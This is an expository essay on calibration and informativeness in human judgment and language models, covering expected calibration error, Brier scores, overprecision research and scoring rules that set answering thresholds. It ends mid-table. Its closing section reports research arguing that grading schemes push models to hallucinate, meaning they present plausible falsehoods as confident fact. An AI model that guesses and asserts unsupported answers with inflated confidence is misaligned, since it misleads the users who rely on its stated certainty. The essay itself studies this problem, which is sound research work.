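# Do more capable language models become more informative at the cost of calibration?

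## Informative answers and calibrated confidence

People who are unsure of an answer have to decide how precise to be. Someone who half remembers when a bridge opened can reply "1931", "the 1930s" or "before the war". The exact year is the most useful reply but also the most likely to be wrong. Psychologists and weather forecasters have studied this choice for decades. Computer scientists now study it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The worry is that a model may give the exact year even when it has no grounds for it.

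### Accuracy, informativeness and grain

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Informativeness* is how much an answer narrows the possibilities, so "1931" is more informative than "the 1930s". Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the two as competing objectives and modelled how people weigh them. Speakers adjust the *grain* of an answer, its level of precision, from fine (an exact date) to coarse (a century). Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, give the example of a witness who does not remember that an accident happened at 5:17 but can place it between 5:00 and 5:30, or in the late afternoon. The witness can also *abstain* by saying "I don't know".

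An accuracy figure means little unless we know how specific the statements are. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Fisher tested people's memory of a filmed robbery soon after they watched it and again after 40 days. People volunteered as many statements the second time, and about 90% were correct in both tests, but their memory had faded and the later statements were less specific.

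Language models raise the same issue. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate it with a model that gives several different birthdays for Einstein, all of them in 1879. Picking one of the birthdays would be a guess, and abstaining would throw away a year that the model has right. To put a number on what the year is worth, they compare the uncertainty before the answer, $\Omega^{\text{prior}}$, with the uncertainty that remains at grain $\ell$, and divide by the most that any answer could achieve:

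$$G(\ell)=\frac{\log\left(\Omega^{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega^{\text{prior}}/\Omega^{\star}\right)}$$

For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and treat a single day as the finest grain, $\Omega^{\star}$. A correct full date scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. The starting span is a convention, and changing it changes the scores (with a span of 100 years, a correct year would score 0.44). But any such scale gives a correct coarse answer some credit, while a plain count of exact matches gives it none.

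### Calibration, coverage and overprecision

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 200 answers, 160 of them should be correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. That 9-point gap is an average across very different tasks, as the models were overconfident on law-school logic problems and mostly underconfident on science trivia.

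When the answer is a quantity, researchers usually ask for a range. *Coverage*, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If someone gives 100 ranges with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should contain the true value. People fall far short of this. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, cite a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which students gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% sure of. The ranges missed the true value 42% of the time instead of 2%.

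Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), define *overprecision* as excessive certainty that one's answer is right. For example, a person's 90% ranges for the lengths of rivers might contain the true length less than half the time. They distinguish it from overestimation (a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three) and overplacement (she believes she came top but half the class beat her). The distinction matters for testing models because a single two-option question can't separate overprecision from overestimation, since anyone who is too sure of the answer also overrates their performance. Testers can avoid this problem by asking for ranges.

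### Two scores and two forecasters

The commonest measure of calibration in machine learning is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

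Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. For example, suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions with two options each. Forecaster A always says 50% and is right 50 times. Forecaster B always says 90% and is right 80 times.

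A's confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its ECE is 0. Its confidence always differs from the outcome by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.5², or 0.25. B's confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0.10. B's 80 right answers each have a squared error of 0.01 and its 20 wrong answers each have one of 0.81, so its Brier score is 0.17. Anyone making a decision would prefer B's answers despite the miscalibration, because A's are no more useful than a coin flip.

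It would be a mistake to conclude that B's boldness is what makes B better. The table adds three variants.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on every question | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% on every question | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B, more modest | 80% on every question | 80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| A, bolder | 90% on every question | 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
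| C | 100% on 60 questions, 50% on 40 | 80 (all 60, then 20 of 40) | 0 | 0.10 |

If B had said 80%, its Brier score would have improved to 0.16, so overconfidence worsens its score by 0.01. B still beats A because it knows more. If A started saying 90% without learning anything, its score would get much worse. Some loss of calibration is acceptable when it comes with enough extra knowledge, but it has no benefit by itself.

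Forecaster C gets as many answers right as B but has the best score in the table, because its confidence is higher on the questions it gets right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. C's AUROC is 0.875. A and B each have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, because each gives every answer the same confidence.

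A "climatological" forecaster issues the long-run average every day. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts by such a forecaster and by an ideal one who knows the current state of the atmosphere. Both passed a standard calibration check, although the climatological forecasts had twice the variance. The paper therefore proposes "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", where sharpness means how concentrated a forecast is. This seems right as a goal, but as a strict test it would reject any miscalibrated forecaster, however informative, and keep the climatological one. For ranking real forecasters, the paper recommends proper scoring rules, which address calibration and sharpness together. The Brier score is one such rule. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM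 Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimize the Brier score, whereas a model can push its expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy every time.

A confidence signal can be better calibrated but less informative. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the agreement among their repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), because it stayed near the 28% average. The agreement signal had about twice the power to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it had the better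 Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

### Where to read a model's confidence

That comparison already involves two ways of reading how confident a model is. There are three in common use.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model computes, at each step, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer, which researchers often adjust for length. *Agreement among repeated samples* can be measured from the answers alone. Researchers ask the same question ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers have the same meaning. *Verbalized confidence* is the confidence the model states when asked, such as "90%" or "fairly confident".

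The confidence a model states in words can differ greatly from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports verbalized confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that got 16% of the questions right, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 by token probability and 0.78 by verbalized confidence.

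Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes an answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a model's answers fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers had an average token confidence of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of answers by token confidence changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of verbalized confidence was 0.70 in both comparisons. On average, token confidence therefore discriminated worse than verbalized confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt.

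Verbalized confidence is just as inconsistent. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for errors. The three versions barely correlated, with a highest correlation of 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed when given the option.

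Calling a model "calibrated" is incomplete without saying which confidence signal was measured, and the signal that matters depends on the purpose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that users see only the text, so stated confidence and hedges matter to them, while token probabilities are mainly useful to developers. They also checked the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

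Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. After this rescaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.90. The rescaling could not have changed it, because dividing every score by the same number preserves the order of the answers.

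### How developers train a model

How readily a model gives a definite answer may depend on how its developers trained it, which they do in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. A base model has broad knowledge but, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, nothing in that objective ensures that it follows instructions. Everything after this is *post-training*. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers then train the main model to score well with the second, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes in detail. The last stage is reinforcement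 learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model trained this way, explains that where a program can check every answer, developers don't need a model of human preferences, which would be noisy. These stages reward different things, namely matching text, pleasing raters and getting correct answers, and none of these is calibration in the stated sense.

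### Knowing more and being readier to assert

One model may answer more precisely than another because it knows more or because it requires less confidence in an answer before giving it. In Goldsmith and colleagues' account of human memory reports, a monitoring process assesses how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, and a control process compares that assessment with a threshold. In the simplest version, a witness asked when something happened tries the nearest minute, then the nearest five minutes, then the nearest fifteen, and stops at the first answer she is, say, 90% sure of. Her answer will be more precise if her memory is better or her threshold is lower.

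A model's *answering threshold* is the confidence above which it answers instead of abstaining or giving a coarser answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right when it had to answer every one. When they added an option to abstain and a warning to be careful, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The model itself had not changed, but it withheld many correct answers because its confidence in them was below its threshold, which the researchers estimated at about 77%.

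Accuracy alone cannot show which of the two processes is responsible. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize when a task calls for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. In a related test, one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was biased against acting and another was biased toward it. These results concern decisions about whether to act, so they apply only by analogy to how precisely a model answers a question. They do suggest that ability and readiness can vary separately.

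A model that used to answer "the 1930s" and now answers "1931" may know more, in the sense that it would get the year right more often if it had to give one. Or it may know exactly as much as before and be more willing to assert a specific year. Only the second change can make calibration worse, and it doesn't always. A model that says "1931, but I'm only 40% sure" is still calibrated if it is right 40% of the time. Calibration gets worse when the model gives a more specific answer without lowering its confidence to match, whether it states that confidence or implies it with a flat assertion.

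To determine whether larger models, and models with more training to be helpful, give more specific answers than their knowledge supports, a study would need to compare models' accuracy and confidence at the same level of specificity and state how it measures confidence. Finding that these models give more precise answers or make more errors in total would not be enough, because a model that attempts more questions can make more errors and still be well calibrated.

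## How people trade accuracy against informativeness

Alpert and Raiffa urged their students, whose 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time, to "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (the two ends of the range), as quoted in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023). The ranges stayed too narrow, and later studies have found much the same. Yaniv and Foster cite a 1992 study by Russo and Schoemaker in which business managers gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries. Between 38% and 58% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the group. In a 2024 experiment, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, only 30% to 35% of the 90% ranges did.

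This is odd, because anyone can raise their hit rate without extra knowledge by giving wider ranges. People may not realize how far off they might be, which would be true overprecision. Or they may narrow the range knowingly, because a very wide one is useless to whoever asked.

### What listeners want from an estimate

Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, describe two men who both arrive at a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to come at 5:00 and Bill "fivish". John seems later, because listeners judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed.

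Listeners also put up with some error to get a precise answer. In one of the 1995 experiments, Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140 to 150" or "50 to 300". Only the second contains the right number, yet 90% of respondents preferred the first.

Speakers have good reason to go along with this preference. A listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but finds out only later, if at all, whether it was right. Yaniv and Foster suggest that this difference in timing pushes people towards precise answers. The habit can persist even when a broader answer would serve people better. They cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people read a description of someone and predicted, for example, whether the person belonged to the physics department or to the natural sciences in general.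 The broader category can't be less likely than the narrower one inside it, but people often chose the narrower one, in one experiment even though the broader one had the higher expected payoff.

People do not always prefer precise estimates. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, describes an early study by Teigen in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. But when Teigen asked other people which estimate they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one. People also trusted weather forecasts more when the forecasts gave a range instead of a single figure. The UN result therefore probably depends on the kind of question, because a well-informed person could simply know the number of member countries.

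### Three ways of asking for a range

Yaniv and Foster's 1997 paper studied speakers rather than listeners. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The first group saw several scales for each question, ranging from a single interval that covered every possibility to very fine divisions such as single years. They marked one interval on one scale, answering as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second group gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

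The researchers compared the groups using the *error-to-precision ratio*, which is the distance between the best guess and the truth, divided by the width of the range. If someone says that the UN had 120 to 140 members, the midpoint is 29 too low and the range is 20 wide, so the ratio is about 1.5. The range "130 to 132" has almost the same error, but its ratio is 14. When the best guess is the midpoint, a range contains the truth only if the ratio is 0.5 or less.

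| Method | Ranges containing the truth | Typical error-to-precision ratio | Widening needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scale | 55% | 0.70 | 9 times |
| 95% range | 43% | 1.08 | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 0.71 | 15 times |

Asking people for 95% certainty did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other two methods, and nobody in that group came close to 95% coverage. To reach it, the best-calibrated person would have had to make every range five times as wide, and the median person 17 times as wide. If someone's intuitive range for the US population is 200 to 260 million, making it five times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide gives a range from below zero to 740 million.

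No single correction factor would have suited everyone, since the middle half of the group needed factors from 11 to 25. In a comment published with *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron says that, as he reads the research, no mathematical fix works consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot.

The width of a range did reflect the person's uncertainty. In the first group, people who chose a fine scale were right about as often as people who chose a coarse one: 56% of the time on the finest scale and 51% on the second coarsest. If they had used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right 5% of the time. They evidently saved the fine scales for questions they knew more about. Width also predicted error in all three groups, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Yaniv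 and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a forecast of the size of the error. In the first group, a person who named a decade was usually wrong by less than two decades and very rarely by a century.

### A model of the trade-off

In 1995, Yaniv and Foster proposed a model that adds a penalty for inaccuracy, based on the error-to-precision ratio, to a penalty for being uninformative, which grows with the width of the range. People's rankings of estimates in three experiments supported the model. Ackerman and Goldsmith write in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) that the logarithm of the width approximates how people judge differences in informativeness. On a logarithmic scale, widening a range from 10 to 20 years loses as much informativeness as widening it from 50 to 100 years.

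A simple version for illustration is

$$L(g)=\frac{e}{g}+a\ln g$$

Here $g$ is the width of the range, $e$ is the error that the speaker expects in their best guess, and $a$ is the weight they put on being informative. A wider range shrinks the first term and increases the second. To find the best width, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{e}{g^{2}}+\frac{a}{g}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\frac{e}{a}$$

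If the errors follow a normal distribution, the coverage of the resulting ranges depends only on $a$. It is about 58% for $a=0.5$, 31% for $a=1$ and 16% for $a=2$. Coverage would reach 95% at about $a=0.2$.

The UN example gives a rough idea of the weight people use. The error-to-precision ratio is 1.4 for "140 to 150" and 0.06 for "50 to 300". Under this formula, anyone with a weight above 0.42 prefers the narrower estimate. If people used that weight to set their ranges, at most 66% of them would contain the truth. The ordinary preference for "140 to 150" is therefore enough to produce poor coverage, even in someone who judges their uncertainty perfectly.

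The formula also shows what can make a range narrower. Suppose someone is estimating the date of a historical event, and compare these cases:

| | Actual expected error | Error the speaker expects | Weight $a$ | Width of range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 years | 10 years | 0.5 | 20 years | 58% |
| Knows more | 5 years | 5 years | 0.5 | 10 years | 58% |
| Keener to be informative | 10 years | 10 years | 1 | 10 years | 31% |
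| Overrates own knowledge | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 | 10 years | 31% |
| Knows more and is keener | 5 years | 5 years | 1 | 5 years | 31% |

Halving the error halves the width without changing coverage. Raising the weight on informativeness also halves the width, but it lowers coverage. Any claim that a person or a language model has become bolder therefore requires evidence that coverage fell at the same stated confidence. In the last row, a speaker goes from 20-year ranges to 5-year ones partly by learning and partly by becoming bolder, and the fall in coverage reflects only the boldness.

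Coverage does not distinguish a speaker who is keen to be informative from one who overrates their own knowledge, because both give 10-year ranges that contain the truth 31% of the time. Decades of measuring hit rates have therefore not settled what causes overprecision, so researchers have had to find other kinds of evidence.

If errors were normally distributed, ranges that contain the truth 43% of the time would need to be about 3.5 times as wide to contain it 95% of the time. In the 1997 results, the median person in the 95% group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide, and in about one case in 18 the truth lay more than ten widths from the middle of the range. A constant wish to be informative doesn't easily explain these few very large errors, because it would shrink every range in the same proportion. They look more like cases where people didn't realize how little they knew. The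 argument isn't conclusive, though, since people may reasonably expect an occasional huge error, and then an honest 95% range would have to be very wide too.

The formula also oversimplifies how people feel about errors, because it treats an error of 20 years as exactly twice as bad as one of 10. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) proposes that each further year of error matters less to people than the one before. A different penalty for error would change the coverage figures, but we would still need to separate better knowledge from greater boldness.

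### How people choose a grain

In the model, precision balances two penalties. People may use a simpler rule and stop at the first answer they are sure enough of, as the accident witness does. To test this, Goldsmith and colleagues asked 40 students 40 questions and had them give two answers to each, one fine and one coarse. For example, the students had to name a 3-year period and a 10-year period for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then went back over the list and chose which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

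Ackerman and Goldsmith report that people chose the fine answer for about 55% of the questions in this experiment and two that followed it. People tended to choose the coarse answer when their confidence in the fine one was low. A single confidence threshold for each person accounted for about 90% of the choices, while a model in which people compared the expected value of both answers accounted for 76%. When the experimenters paid relatively more for correct fine answers, people lowered their thresholds and gave more fine answers.

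The rule works poorly when someone knows almost nothing. Asked when Disney's *Snow White* came out, a person with no idea would have to reply "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure, and hardly anyone talks like that. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second threshold, a minimum level of informativeness below which an answer sounds ridiculous. People who know a fair amount can find an answer that meets both thresholds, but those who know little must either say "I don't know" or give an answer that falls short of one.

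To see which standard people relax, the researchers gave 24 students 20 moderately difficult questions and 20 very hard ones. The students could answer with any range, as long as they tried to be as helpful as possible to a friend, and then stated their confidence. In a second round, they answered again using ranges whose width the researchers had set to be coarse but still reasonable.

| | Moderate questions | Very hard questions |
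|---|---|---|
| Correct, own choice of width | 63% | 37% |
| Average confidence, own choice of width | 71% | 60% |
| Correct, width set by experimenters | 70% | 25% |
| Average confidence, width set by experimenters | 76% | 58% |
| Answers below own confidence threshold | 27% | 45% |

The researchers estimated an average threshold of 69% from the spread of each student's confidence ratings, and 71% by comparing the two rounds. By the first estimate, students went below their own threshold on 45% of the very hard questions and 27% of the moderate ones, even though they could have made those ranges as wide as they liked. A second group answered the first round without stating any confidence and chose ranges of much the same width, so students in the first group weren't relying on low confidence ratings as a disclaimer for narrow ranges.

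These numbers let us roughly separate the two explanations of narrow ranges. On the very hard questions, the students were 60% confident in the answers they gave, below their usual standard of around 70%, and only 37% of the answers were correct. They knowingly accepted the drop of about 10 points from their usual standard to give a helpful answer, but were unaware of the further 23-point gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

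The second round seems to be even stronger evidence against the idea that people merely want to be informative. The students couldn't choose the width of the ranges, so a wish to be helpful could not have narrowed them, yet the students were 58% confident and only 25% correct. But some of that gap comes from how the researchers picked the questions.

### The hard-easy effect

Ackerman and Goldsmith chose their very hard questions because an earlier group of students had mostly failed to answer them at the set width. Researchers who select questions this way can expect to find overconfidence, because people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*.

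People can be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones without being biased. Suppose a woman takes many quizzes, half of them hard and half easy, and gets 50% right on the hard ones and 90% right on the easy ones. If she can't tell in advance which kind she has, her best estimate for every quiz is 70%. She is then 20 points overconfident on the hard quizzes and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones, though her estimates are right on average. If she can partly tell how hard a quiz is, she might estimate 60% for the hard ones and 80% for the easy ones, which shrinks the errors to 10 points each.

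This is regression to the mean. Her confidence is an imperfect guide to her accuracy, so when someone groups the quizzes by how well she did, her confidence varies less than her results. Perfect calibration on every quiz would require her to know how hard each one is before seeing the answers. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, draws the lesson for research: before calling people irrational, one should work out how far a rational person's confidence would deviate from calibration on the same test. (Language models show the pattern too, as in the study by Michael and colleagues.)

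However, the hard-easy effect can't explain why ranges are too narrow in general. If it were the only cause, people would give ranges that are too wide on easy questions. In an online essay, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern say that studies asking people for ranges virtually never find this.

### Rational guessing

Dorst and Mandelkern think that people who give narrow ranges are mostly answering a different question from the one researchers asked. In everyday conversation, a question such as "How many people live in Britain?" is a request for a good guess, which balances the chance of being right against the number of alternatives it rules out. When someone asks for a "90% confidence interval", people hear another request for a guess and more or less ignore the unfamiliar number.

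This would explain why the requested confidence level makes so little difference to the width of people's ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Dorst and Mandelkern cite another study in which 99% ranges were not significantly wider than 75% ranges. If people were honestly reporting their beliefs, they would have to think that the truth almost never falls just outside their 75% range, which is implausible.

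People also seem to know that their ranges contain the truth less often than they should. One study in the essay asked participants for ten 90% ranges, then asked how many contained the truth. Participants who had followed the instructions should have said nine, but the average answer was six. Actual hit rates for 90% ranges are typically 40% to 60%, so most of the shortfall seems to come from something other than false confidence. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) similarly reports that people were overconfident when they produced ranges, but that the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the truth.

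The essay's most distinctive claim is that the form of a question affects whether people have a reason to trade accuracy for informativeness. If the possible populations of Britain are divided into ten bands of 10 million each, "60 to 80 million" rules out eight bands and "50 to 100 million" rules out only five, so the narrower range is more informative. But if people are asked for a number that the population is 95% likely to exceed, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million", because each is a single number and a complete answer. A person who wants to be informative therefore has a reason to narrow the range but no reason to raise the single number. In a study that used both methods to get 80% ranges, 39% of the ranges contained the truth when people gave them directly, compared with 57% when people gave the lower and upper limits separately.

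This is good evidence that the form of the question matters, but 57% is still well short of 80%. According to the essay, asking for the limits separately removes the pressure to be informative, so something else must explain the remaining 23-point gap.

### Too sure without trying to be informative

Winman and colleagues' naive sampling model offers an alternative explanation for the difference between producing and judging ranges, without assuming that people want to be informative. In this model, people estimate a quantity by recalling a few relevant values and treating them as representative of the rest. Small samples rarely include extreme values, so if someone recalls four values at random and gives the range from the smallest to the largest, that range will on average cover only 60% of the full distribution. But if they judge a range that someone else has set, they can count how many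 of the four values fall inside it, and that share will be right on average. The same person will then look overconfident when producing ranges and well calibrated when judging them. *The samplr package*, a 2026 paper on software that simulates human judgment, still builds on this idea.

So the finding that people judge their own ranges more realistically doesn't favor either account, although Dorst and Mandelkern count it as support for rational guessing. The naive sampling model has more trouble explaining ranges that don't change with the confidence level at all, since a person could widen the range beyond the values that came to mind.

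Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, examined another innocent explanation for why people look overconfident, that their ranges might have the right width on average but vary at random. Ranges that are too narrow lose more hits than ranges that are too wide gain, so the overall hit rate falls. The researchers found that this does happen, but the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow for what people knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% range cut to 40% of its proper width contains the truth about 39% of the time.

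That result shows how narrow people's ranges are, but not whether they narrowed them on purpose. *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) comes closer to answering that question. It divided all the possible answers into intervals and asked people to give each one a probability, so they had to consider even the outcomes they thought unlikely. Overprecision fell significantly. This fits the general theory later proposed in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022), that people are too sure because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. But rational guessing also predicts the improvement. People who have to assign a probability to every interval can't choose a narrow range, so the pressure to be informative should mostly disappear.

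Soll and colleagues used the same method in three experiments on everyday matters such as commute times, house prices and temperatures, and people were still overconfident. A question might be how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. The answer is uncertain because workers differ from one another and because the respondent doesn't know exactly how they differ. People allowed roughly the right amount for the variation among workers. But they hardly spread out their probabilities to allow for the chance that their picture of Philadelphia was wrong, even though they knew their knowledge was limited.

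Moore, Carter and Yang had people predict where a ball would land after bouncing through rows of pegs. People's predictions were more spread out than the results, yet their confidence ranges contained the outcome too rarely. Soll and colleagues explain that a person who may be wrong about the middle of the distribution needs a wider range than someone who knows it. People did widen their ranges for this reason, but not by enough.

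Researchers can also measure overprecision without asking for a range or a probability. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* did this by varying the penalties for errors. Suppose guessing too low carries nine times the penalty of guessing too high. People should then raise their guess to the value they think has a 90% chance of being high enough, which is a large increase if they are very unsure and a small one if they are nearly certain. The participants adjusted their guesses less than their actual knowledge warranted, as if they were more certain than they should have been. They had no listener to impress with a narrow range, and adjusting too little could only increase their expected penalty.

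The result, together with the probabilities that people assigned to commute times, makes it hard to believe that people give narrow ranges only because they want to be helpful. However, the habit of giving a best guess may persist even when errors have bad consequences.

### Missing an explicit target

Suppose someone is asked for a 95% range and gives one they think is only 60% likely to contain the truth. Disagreement over whether this is a mistake is partly disagreement over what they were trying to do. A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that giving such a range would be irrational if the person understood the request, could meet it and stood to gain by doing so.

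The authors replied that most studies don't reward people for their answers. Paying for accuracy alone would encourage absurdly wide ranges. Paying people to get exactly 90% of their ranges right would be no better, because a respondent could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth that is certain to be wrong. This reply is weaker than it looks, because some payment rules make an honest range the best strategy. They pay less for wider ranges and add a steep penalty that grows with the size of each miss.

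Their other reply is that habits are worth having even if they sometimes cause mistakes. People trying to name the ink color of a word often read the word instead, but nobody concludes that reading quickly is irrational. Similarly, a habit of giving informative answers may serve people well at dinner parties even if it leads them astray in psychology experiments.

That seems a fair explanation of why people miss the target, but wanting to be informative only justifies choosing a narrow range, not attaching the wrong confidence to it. Saying "200 to 260 million, and I'm about half sure" is as precise as giving the same range with 95% confidence, and it is honest. In most of these experiments the researchers had fixed the confidence level, so respondents couldn't give that answer and had to choose between a useless range and a misleading one. A speaker who chooses both the range and the stated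 confidence can avoid that dilemma, so the same excuse doesn't apply.

The harm from this mismatch depends on the listener. A friend who hears "between 5:00 and 5:30" will treat it as a rough guide and won't be surprised by an arrival at 5:40. An engineer who takes a 95% range for how high a river might rise literally could build the flood wall too low.

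## When a scoring rule rewards guessing

On most exams a blank answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so a student who doesn't know the answer may as well guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models face the same incentive. They define a *hallucination* as a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, and they trace hallucinations to how developers train models and how benchmarks grade them. Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), revises the argument and adds an experiment. The mathematics is fairly simple and holds up, but it is much harder to show that the incentive actually led models to hallucinate.

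### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)k$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. On a five-option exam question, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold at 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Random guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should still guess.

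Examiners can set the same threshold by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 75%, as it does with a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a threshold of 85% means that a right answer gains 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. For a given threshold, the best decision is the same in all three versions, because they differ only in where zero lies and how large a point is.

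The formula gives the threshold a test-taker should use, but a model may use a different one. It assumes that the model's estimate of $p$ is accurate. A model with 80% confidence in its answers that is right only half the time will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of one point per question.

### One state of knowledge, three answers

The same arithmetic applies to choosing how specific an answer to give. Suppose a model is 20% sure of the day a bridge opened, 60% sure of the year and 90% sure of the decade. An examiner gives 1 point for the right day, 0.6 for the right year and 0.3 for the right decade. The table shows the expected score for each answer, and the last column shows it under exact-match grading, where only the full date counts.

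| Answer | Chance of being right | Graded credit, no penalty | Graded credit, penalty of 1 | Exact match, no penalty |
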